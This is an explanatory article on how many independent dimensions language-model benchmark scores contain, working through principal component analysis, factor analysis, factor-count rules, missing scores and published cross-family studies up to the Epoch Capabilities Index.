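# How many independent indicators do language-model benchmarks provide?

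## What does it mean to say that benchmark scores have few dimensions?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems. In HellaSwag, the model reads short scenes and picks the most plausible of four continuations for each. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. No single benchmark covers everything people want to know about a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents), so developers and outside researchers watch many at once. Google released its Gemini 3 model with a table of results on nineteen benchmarks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI itself combines thirty-nine benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities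 Index. The index makes it possible to compare even models released so far apart that any one benchmark would be too hard for the older model or too easy for the newer one.

Lists like these work as dashboards. Each score is an indicator, meaning a measured quantity that someone watches for signs of a change in AI capability or risk. But the scores tend to rise and fall together. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at law and reading comprehension too. When statisticians analyse many models on many benchmarks, they typically find that one to three underlying variables account for most of the differences in scores. This is what people mean when they say that benchmark scores have few dimensions. Forty scores that rise and fall together may therefore carry little more information than a single score, though they may also confirm one another, which would be useful.

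### Models, scores and warnings

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a score in each cell. In practice, some scores are missing. The matrix in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells are filled, because testers stop running old benchmarks on new models and rarely run new benchmarks on old models.

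The rows also provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests, because many models belong to a model family. Models in a family come from one developer, share a training recipe and differ mainly in size or version. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and kept 591 for their main analysis. They removed near-copies, partly by looking for models with almost the same name and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

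A score becomes a warning only when it crosses a level, or departs from a trend, that someone has decided matters. For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "alert thresholds" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks. These thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, Google looks more closely and makes a response plan. If Google then judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include moving the threshold.

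Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Together the benchmarks produced a single warning, and it is not obvious how much more useful that is than a warning from one good benchmark.

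Some warning schemes depend on counting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies indications and warning, a method that intelligence agencies use, to the danger that operators can no longer restrain an AI system. It separates indicators (behaviours that might signal trouble) from indications (documented cases of them) and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. Several research findings that converge on the same indicator are enough for level 2, and the criteria for level 4 include three or more indicators converging in a single case. Counting findings this way makes sense only if they are to some degree independent.

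### Correlation and variance in a small table

The statistics are easiest to follow on a small example. Here are invented scores for five models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 75 |

Correlation measures how closely the models' positions on one benchmark match their positions on another. The calculation multiplies each model's distances above or below the average on the two benchmarks, adds up the products over all models, and rescales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. At 1 the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. Models D and E are above average on every benchmark, which pushes the correlations up. Model C is average at mathematics and worst at coding, so it adds nothing to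 the sum for that pair. In this table the correlation is 0.7 for all three pairs. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The law scores have a narrower range than the other two, and analysts usually rescale each benchmark to a variance of 1 so that none dominates because its scores are more spread out. Three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this total as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance remains.

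A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. Dividing the eigenvalue by the total variance gives the "variance explained". In the example, the first component weights the three benchmarks equally and has an eigenvalue of 2.4, while the other two have eigenvalues of 0.3 each. The first component therefore explains 80% of the variance, and a researcher might well report that the three benchmarks have essentially one dimension.

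Models A, B and C have the same value on the first component, although A is the best of the three at law, B at coding and C at mathematics. The differences between them are all in the remaining 20% of the variance. Without D and E, all three correlations between the benchmarks are −0.5. The correlations in the full table are positive because D and E are better than the other models at everything. The number of dimensions therefore depends on both the set of benchmarks and the set of models, as *BenchScope* (2026), an analysis of 22 benchmarks, emphasizes.

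### Why a short list proves little

The example is a case of a general formula. Take K benchmarks, each with variance 1, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation r, zero or above. By symmetry the first component weights them all equally. The plain sum of the K scores has variance K + K(K − 1)r, where K comes from the benchmarks' own variances and the rest from the pairs, each of which enters twice. Equal weights whose squares add up to 1 divide this by K, so the first eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)r. The total variance is K, and the first component's share of it is

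(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With K = 3 and r = 0.7, this gives the 80% above. Ilić and Gignac provide a more realistic value for r. They correlated twelve tests across their 591 models, and all 66 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. The table shows the first component's share for that average, for a weak correlation and for no correlation.

| Number of benchmarks | r = 0.73 | r = 0.3 | r = 0 |
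|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 48% | 25% |
| 12 | 75% | 36% | 8% |
| 40 | 74% | 32% | 2.5% |

The correlation between benchmarks is the same throughout any one column, but the first component's share of the variance falls as the number of benchmarks grows. With K uncorrelated benchmarks, the share is still 1/K. Two weakly correlated benchmarks (r = 0.3) give the first component 65% of the variance. With forty benchmarks, the correlation would have to be about 0.64 to give the same share. A high share from a few benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of a common dimension, and a percentage means very little without the number of benchmarks.

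As the list gets longer, the share approaches r. *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (Akama, 2022) proves that this also holds for correlations estimated from a sample, when the scores follow a normal distribution and the sample grows along with the number of variables.

Real correlations are never all equal, so putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share. In Krakauer's figures for seven models released between April and September 2024, four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73, and the first component's share was 80%, which matches the formula. For four later models, the average was 0.43, which gives a minimum of 57%, and the actual share was 64%. These samples are tiny, so they illustrate the arithmetic but little else.

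In the data behind Epoch AI's index, the first component accounts for about half of the variance. This result is stronger than it sounds because of the number of benchmarks. With only two unrelated benchmarks, the first component would also account for half, but this analysis included at least eighteen. If their scores were unrelated, the share would be about 6%.

Two qualifications apply to all such percentages. In a finite sample, chance raises the first component's share above 1/K even when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, so careful analysts compare the share with what random data of the same shape produce. Principal component analysis also treats all variance, including measurement error, as shared among the benchmarks, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. Factor models allow for error specific to each benchmark.

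### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported a positive manifold in 1904, long before language models existed. He published correlations between six measures of boys at a preparatory school: their standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and how finely they could tell two musical tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. Their average is 0.61, so by the formula a first component would account for at least two-thirds of the variance. Surprisingly, the lowest correlation was between music and tone discrimination, each of which correlated more strongly with classics than with the other.

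Spearman concluded that such different activities correlate because they all draw, in varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He wrote that this principle needed far more evidence, and he declined to discuss what the function was. Later research on people has confirmed the correlations. Ilić and Gignac put their typical average at 0.45 to 0.50, well below the 0.73 they found for language models.

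Psychologists still dispute the meaning of the general factor, the factor on which all the tests in a battery load positively (a loading is the strength of the relation between one test and one factor). Krakauer separates two claims that have long shared the name g. Psychometric g is a summary of the correlations, and it exists wherever there is a positive manifold. Psychological g is a single mental capacity that causes the tests to correlate. One can accept the summary without accepting the cause, just as a consumer price index can summarize price rises without causing them. Rival explanations involve no single capacity. Each test may draw on a sample of many small processes, with the samples overlapping, or separate abilities may help one another grow.

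The same ambiguity exists for language models. A single ability may govern performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, or developers may work separately on many abilities because their customers want all of them. Epoch AI observes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. A large first component is therefore good evidence that scores move together, but it does little to show which explanation is right.

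### Different things and independent checks

How useful a dashboard is depends on how many different things its benchmarks measure and how many independent checks there are on each. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to both.

Two of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used, one on European history and one on US history, correlate at 0.97 across the 591 models, so for practical purposes they measure one thing. They are only partly independent checks on it. They contain different questions, so a badly worded question in one doesn't affect the other. But both come from the same examination-style collection, MMLU, and use the same four-choice format. If the collection had leaked into the models' training data, both scores would be too high, and their close agreement would be falsely reassuring.

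A low correlation can also be misleading. The lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, is between sets of 51 and 41 questions that Ilić and Gignac took from the same elementary mathematics test. Few people would say the two sets measure separate abilities. Short tests are noisy, and noise lowers correlations, so part of what looks like a second dimension may be measurement error.

*BenchScope* estimates how many different things benchmarks measure. Its measure of effective dimensionality equals 1 when all tasks rank the models in the same way and rises as the rankings diverge. By that measure, benchmarks are narrower than their designers claim. Any such figure is calculated from the scores alone, so it cannot show why they agree. Scores can agree because they track the same real change in the models or because they share the same error, and the correlation is high either way. Spearman noted in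 1904 that repeated measurements of one ability may agree partly because they have "the same constant fallacies". To find out which explanation applies, one has to check who wrote the questions, how the answers were marked, and what the models had already seen in training.

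## How are latent factors extracted, and how is their number decided?

Analysts extract dimensions from a score matrix using either principal component analysis or factor analysis. They also need a rule for how many dimensions to keep, and usually have to deal with missing scores. Any of these choices can change the number of dimensions they find, which in one recent dataset ranged from one to four or more.

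### Principal component analysis step by step

The invented table of five models and three benchmarks illustrates the calculation. The first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The mathematics scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The second step is to put the correlations into a square matrix R, with a row and a column for each benchmark. In the example, R has 1s on the diagonal and 0.7 everywhere else.

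The third step is to find the eigenvectors of R. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one per benchmark, that keeps its proportions when R multiplies it. For the weights 1, 1, 1, each row of R gives 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, so the result is the same list multiplied by 2.4, the first eigenvalue from before. The weights 1, −1, 0 are also an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Dividing the first list by √3 makes each weight 0.58, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1.

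Finally, the analyst computes each model's score on the component and each benchmark's loading. A model's score is the weighted sum of its standardised benchmark scores, which is 2.45 for model E, 1.22 for D and −1.22 for each of A, B and C. A benchmark's loading is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, here 0.58 × 1.55 = 0.89. The loading is also the correlation between the benchmark and the component. Its square, 0.80, is the share of the benchmark's variance that the component captures.

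### What factor analysis sets aside

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few latent factors, plus a part that belongs to that benchmark alone. If the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with the specific parts, the correlation matrix must have the form

R = LL′ + Ψ.

L is the table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, and L′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Ψ (psi) has the specific variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the factors have to account for all the correlations between benchmarks. Each benchmark's variance of 1 splits into its communality, which is the sum of its squared loadings, and its uniqueness, which is the rest.

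In the example, one factor with loadings of about 0.84, the square root of 0.70, reproduces the correlations exactly. Each benchmark has a communality of 0.70 and a uniqueness of 0.30. The principal component's loadings of 0.89 would imply correlations of 0.80, which is too high. The component captures 80% of the total variance, while the factor accounts for 70%. The extra ten points are specific variance, some of which any weighted sum of the scores includes.

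Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe a common way to estimate the loadings, called principal axis factoring. The analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of R with guesses at the communalities, computes the eigenvectors, derives loadings from them, and squares the loadings to get better guesses. These steps are repeated until the communalities stop changing. If the first guess in the example is 1, the communalities go from 0.80 to 0.73, 0.71 and finally 0.70. The first round, with 1s still on the diagonal, is principal component analysis, which therefore treats all variance as shared.

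With three benchmarks, an exact fit is unsurprising because one factor has three loadings to match three correlations. With twelve, it has twelve loadings to match 66 correlations, so it may not fit exactly. The difference between the factor's share of the total variance and the first component's also shrinks as benchmarks are added. When all correlations equal r, the factor's share is r regardless of the number of benchmarks. For two benchmarks correlated at 0.3, the factor's share is 30% and the first component's is 65%. For twelve correlated at 0.73, the shares are 73% and 75%.

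Specific variance includes both measurement error and variance from any real ability that only one benchmark on the list measures. The model cannot separate the two. Adding a second benchmark of the same ability moves the variance they share out of the uniquenesses, and that variance may become a new factor.

Published percentages need careful reading for the same reason. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks on 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort). The first principal component explains 79.4% of the total variance. In a three-factor model, the first factor explains 74.5% of the common variance but only 65% of the total. In a one-factor model, the factor would explain 100% of the common variance by definition.

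### What rotation can change

Many different tables of loadings imply the same correlations, and moving from one to another is called rotation. In an invented example, two benchmarks test mathematics and two test law. Benchmarks in the same field correlate at 0.80, and benchmarks in different fields at 0.48. Here are three solutions with two factors each.

| Benchmark | Unrotated, factors 1 and 2 | Orthogonal rotation, factors 1 and 2 | Oblique rotation, factors 1 and 2 |
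|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.89 and 0 |
| Geometry | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.89 and 0 |
| Contracts | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0.28 and 0.85 | 0 and 0.89 |
| Torts | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0.28 and 0.85 | 0 and 0.89 |

Without rotation, a general factor accounts for 80% of the common variance, and a small factor contrasts mathematics with law. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, and here it produces a mathematics factor and a law factor that account for 50% each. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. Each benchmark then loads on only one factor, and the factors correlate at 0.6.

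The communalities, the fit and the number of factors are the same in all three solutions, so rotation cannot add or remove a dimension. It changes the loadings, the models' scores on each factor, the factors' names, and whether any one factor looks dominant. Zhu chose an oblique rotation because an orthogonal one spreads a strong general factor over artificially independent axes. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the third factor correlated at 0.67 and 0.72 with the other two. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, an orthogonal rotation that tends to produce a few large loadings on each factor. Finding no dominant factor after varimax is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks lack one.

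### How far components and factors agree

Maimon and colleagues also tested whether the choice of method matters. They scored 60 models on 44 tasks, extracted eight factors, and repeated the analysis with principal components. They compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which multiplies two columns of loadings entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the columns' sums of squares. It equals 1 when the columns are proportional. By convention, two factors with a coefficient of 0.95 or more count as the same, according to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). Beyond the first direction, the congruence between components and factors ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. The models' scores on matching dimensions had rank correlations of only 0.49 to 0.73.

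So the two methods can give quite different results for everything except the main direction. But some of the disagreement may come from rotation, because analysts normally leave principal components unrotated.

It is harder to say whether the factors or the components are better. For the 13 models that also had ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent average of components. Neither did as well as a plain average of the task scores, which reached about 0.86 without any factor analysis.

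*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compared how well the methods predicted held-out subtasks, using 19 subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The factor model, which also accounted for the language models' size, had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask.

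### Rules for the number of factors

Suppose eight benchmarks have eigenvalues of 4.20, 1.40, 1.05, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The table shows how many dimensions the usual rules would keep. The results for parallel analysis use approximate thresholds for random data.

| Rule | What to keep | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | Eigenvalues above 1 | 3 |
| Scree plot | Eigenvalues before the curve levels off | 1 or 3 |
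| Cumulative variance | Enough components to reach 85% of the total | 4 |
| Parallel analysis, 300 models | Eigenvalues above those of random data | 2 |
| Parallel analysis, 30 models | Eigenvalues above those of random data | 1 |

Kaiser's rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component below 1 captures less variance than a single benchmark. But the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so in any real sample some will exceed 1 even if the benchmarks are unrelated. In Krakauer's data for nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would keep that component. In random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1.92 in one case out of twenty.

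A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the point where they stop falling steeply and begin to level off. The invented list drops sharply after the first value and less sharply after the third, and people could reasonably disagree about which drop matters. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), the plot suggested three or four factors. The researchers chose three after two more formal methods, one of which weighs goodness of fit against complexity, indicated that number.

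Worse, the cumulative rule can retain many components when the benchmarks share only one factor. If forty benchmarks share exactly one factor and every pair correlates at 0.73, the first component explains 74% of the variance and the other 39 explain less than 1% each. Reaching 85% then takes 18 components, 17 of which reflect only variance specific to individual benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues got their eight factors by combining an 85% threshold with Kaiser's rule.

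Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of data that have no factors. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a version in which the analyst shuffles each column of the score matrix separately. Each benchmark keeps its own scores, but they are reassigned to random models, which destroys the correlations between benchmarks. The analyst shuffles the matrix many times and keeps the first factor if the largest real eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue in, say, 95% of the shuffled matrices. The analyst then compares the second-largest eigenvalues in the same way, and so on until a factor fails the test.

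This is probably the best of the common rules. Dobriban and Owen cite simulation studies that found it consistently accurate, and when it erred, it usually gave too many factors. But its count depends on the number of models, as the table shows. With more models, chance correlations are smaller, so the thresholds fall and weaker factors pass. This probably helps explain why the rule gave one factor for 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), but five for 4,395 models and the 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Shuffling also treats every model as a separate observation, so the thresholds are too low when many models are near-copies.

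Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that parallel analysis reliably finds large factors under certain conditions but misses smaller ones. One very large factor makes this worse, because shuffling turns its variance into noise and raises the threshold for all the others. Dobriban calls this shadowing. In Zhu's twelve language-model benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components together. The threshold for the second is 1.57, or 64% of that remainder. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, which is below the threshold even though it is about four times the average of the eleven. Finding a single factor in these data is therefore weak evidence against a second one.

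As a remedy, Dobriban and Owen propose subtracting the first factor and looking for others in what remains. A related option is to compare the second factor with random data that contain exactly one factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, did this for twelve models on fifty games. The second factor explained 16% of the variance, compared with 18% in the one-factor data (p = 0.19), so a second factor does not always appear under this fairer test.

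Even two versions of parallel analysis can give different numbers of factors. For eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), the version based on principal components gave two factors and the version based on a factor model gave three.

### Choosing the number by prediction

Another approach is to hide some of the scores, estimate a given number of factors from the rest, and see how well they predict the hidden scores. The analyst repeats this with different numbers of factors and chooses the number with the smallest error. The error is larger with too few factors because the predictions miss real differences between models, and with too many because they fit noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found the smallest error with two factors.

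The number of factors that predicts best can differ from the true number. Dobriban and Owen point out that it can be much smaller, because a real but weak factor may be estimated too poorly to improve prediction. It can also be larger than the number from parallel analysis. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), parallel analysis found at most three factors, but in some cases two factors, or more than three, predicted better.

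Different methods give different numbers of factors for Zhu's data. Kaiser's rule, the scree plot and parallel analysis all give one. An 85% variance threshold would give two, since the first two components together explain 87%. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, gives four. Zhu also predicted each of four benchmarks of economically useful work from the other eleven. The mean squared error was lower than with a single average score by 0.021 with two factors, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five (on scores with a variance of 1). This advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods, and the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

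These counts are all valid, because a factor can be too small to distinguish from chance in 96 rows and still improve predictions slightly. A statement such as "these benchmarks have one dimension" is incomplete unless it gives the rule used to choose the number of factors and the number of models analyzed.

### Missing scores

All of these methods need a complete matrix, or at least a complete set of correlations, but benchmark data are rarely complete. The example table can illustrate the effects of the usual remedies for missing scores. Suppose nobody ran the law benchmark on model E, the best of the five.

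| Treatment of E's law score | Correlation between mathematics and law |
|---|---|
| True score known | 0.70 |
| Leave out model E | 0.40 |
| Fill in the average of the other law scores | 0.28 |
| Fill in the score predicted from mathematics | 0.53 |

Complete-case analysis leaves out every model with a missing score. This avoids made-up data but changes the sample, and here it removes the model that contributed most to the correlation. Filling in the average weakens the correlation further, because it gives the model with the best math score only an average law score. Filling in a prediction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.53 without adding any information. The predicted point lies exactly on the line fitted to the other four models, so it can be mistaken for further evidence of the correlation.

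The harm from complete-case analysis depends on why scores are missing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* dropped only 181 of 4,576 models, after finding no link between missing scores and the models' size, date or overall performance. Zhu kept 96 of 421 configurations, and the conclusions hold only for the kind of model that has scores on the newer economic benchmarks. In Krakauer's matrix, old and new models lack scores on different benchmarks, and only 19 of the 39 models have scores on all five core benchmarks. Fourteen of those 19 date from March 2023 to September 2024, although the matrix spans almost seven years.

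Another option is to calculate each correlation from all the models that have both scores. This uses more of the data, but each correlation then describes a different group of models, and no single group may be able to produce the full set of correlations. For example, if one benchmark correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, those two can't have a correlation of zero in a single group, but they can when the correlations come from different groups. The eigenvalues are then 2.27, 1 and −0.27, and the first two components would appear to explain 109% of the variance.

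Matrix completion assumes that a small number of factors produced the whole matrix, estimates them from the available scores, and uses them to fill in the missing ones. The filled-in values therefore have exactly the assumed number of dimensions. In the matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, only 23.3% of the cells contain a score. Completing it with two factors would fill the other 76.7% from those factors, so a later count of the matrix's dimensions would mostly reflect the choice of two.

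Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid this circularity by testing predictions against real scores they had hidden, and by separately analysing blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. They also merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, which would otherwise have made the scores look more predictable than they are. Before merging, they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. They then dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores. A stricter cut would have left 41 models and 69 benchmarks, with 47.8% of the cells filled. Their prediction results were similar across the cuts they tried, but every cut removes rarely used benchmarks, which may be the ones that measure something different.

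Hidden scores are also an imperfect substitute for missing ones. Public data over-represents popular models on popular benchmarks, but the standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that scores are missing at random. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes that cells that were empty from the start have no known score to check a prediction against. If developers tend not to publish a model's unusually bad results, the missing scores will be harder to predict than the hidden ones, and the test will make the matrix look simpler than it is.

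## What have analyses across model families found?

Since 2023, several research groups have analysed benchmark scores for models from many developers. They largely agree that one dimension dominates. In every analysis whose published figures allow the calculation, the first principal component explains more than half of the variance, and usually at least three-quarters. The groups disagree about the total number of dimensions, and have published counts of one, two, three and eight.

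### Early studies, 2023 to 2024

In the first of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues analysed only 29 models, none newer than March 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. Most pairs of tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.56. They extracted three factors with an oblique rotation and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. The factors explain 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively, and 82% in total (the individual figures are rounded).

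The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues had expected this with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It gave much the same three factors and assigned all but one task, which was based on the Law School Admission Test.

A bigger problem is that a few models dominate two of the factors. Two large InstructGPT models from OpenAI account for 78% of the sum of squared published scores on the reasoning factor. For language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model alone accounts for 56%. OpenAI had trained these models to follow instructions. Across all 29 models, such training correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. The split between these two factors may therefore mostly reflect how one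 developer's training method affected its large and small models. The factor names are also imprecise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that the comprehension factor includes tasks that Burnell had classified as domain knowledge or deductive reasoning.

Later in 2023, a much larger sample gave only one factor. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with 60 tests, 57 of them MMLU subjects. Guessing gives about 25% on a four-choice test, so Ilić dropped every test on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, which left 23. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and one factor explained 85.4% of the total variance. (Ilić's text says 22 tests, but the list of loadings has 23 entries, and only 23 reproduces the reported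 percentage.)

Twenty of the 23 tests are MMLU subjects, which share a source and a format, so high correlations are unsurprising. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a loading of only 0.57, so about two-thirds of its variance is specific to it. Better evidence comes from GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tests, where Ilić got the same result. With 88 models and ten tests, the average correlation was again 0.84, and the factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

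Ilić also correlated the general factors from two random batteries of ten tests each, with no test in common. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99. The batteries came from the original 60 tests, so nearly every comparison was between one set of MMLU subjects and another. Ten subjects are evidently enough to measure the factor reliably, but this doesn't show whether quite different benchmarks would produce the same factor.

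The 85% comes from Ilić's first manuscript, which covered 1,232 models. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 analysis of 591 models and twelve tests produced the later figure of 66%. The two figures are easy to confuse because the 2024 analysis replaced the manuscript in the same online record.

Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four narrower abilities: fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That model failed because it estimated some variances as negative, which is impossible. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. A two-factor model fitted only a little better, and its factors correlated at 0.78. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects all twelve tests and a separate, narrower factor affects the tests of knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of similar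 tests, such as US and European history, correlate more than the factors predict. Loadings average 0.81 on the general factor, which explains 65.6% of the total variance, and 0.50 on the narrower factor.

The drop from 85% to 66% exaggerates the difference between the two datasets. The first principal component for the 591 models still explains at least 75% of the variance. The general factor's share is lower largely because the bifactor model assigns part of the common variance to the narrower factor and the three pairs.

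In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) scored 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Base models have not been instruction-tuned, so the effect that complicates Burnell's factors could not arise. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. If the eight benchmarks had been unrelated, three components would have explained about 38%.

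The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. Within each family, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The second component emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Only one of the eight benchmarks, HumanEval, is a programming test, so the third component may be little more than variance specific to HumanEval. Including models trained specifically on code may also have contributed to it. Ruan and colleagues found similar results for instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.

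### Newer models and harder benchmarks

The general factor also appears in newer data, which suggests it is not just a product of the multiple-choice tests that most of the early studies relied heavily on and that are now easy for strong models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including competition mathematics, long documents and command-line tasks. One factor explains 75% of the total variance. The loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They imply an average correlation of about 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found on much easier tests.

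Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models puzzles adapted from psychological tests. Scores on visual pattern puzzles had a correlation of 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is weak evidence for or against an ability that the general factor misses.

Epoch AI has taken a simpler approach and published the correlations between pairs of benchmarks. It uses rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the distances between their scores. This matters because scores on easy and hard benchmarks rise at different times, which can make a single dimension look like more than one when ordinary correlations are used. Suppose five models differ in a single ability and score 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 100% on an easy benchmark and 0%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% on a hard one.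 The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.74.

The median rank correlation between two benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so adding a benchmark from a new category brings only slightly more variety than adding another from the same one. One passage on Epoch AI's page swaps these two figures, but another says that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them, which confirms that the within-category figure is the higher one. The page also gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, without making clear which is right.

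The individual correlations are imprecise because some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance over 10% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates affects the results. One measure in its collection covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

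At the other extreme, Maimon and colleagues reported eight factors. Their analysis covered 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families and 44 tasks, of which 25 had fixed answers and 19 required the model to write text. The factors include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, graduate-level reasoning, and precision. They don't simply follow task format. GPQA and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers but load on different factors, while a mathematics test and a summarisation test both load on precision.

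Some of the eight may reflect the way Maimon and colleagues measured performance. One language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded all 19 writing tasks. If its grading favoured a certain style, models that write in that style would score higher on many of these tasks, and this bias could look like a shared skill. Kaiser's rule was also lenient here, since about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1 in random data of the same shape. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

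### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes from the start that one dimension is enough. Each model m has one capability, C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

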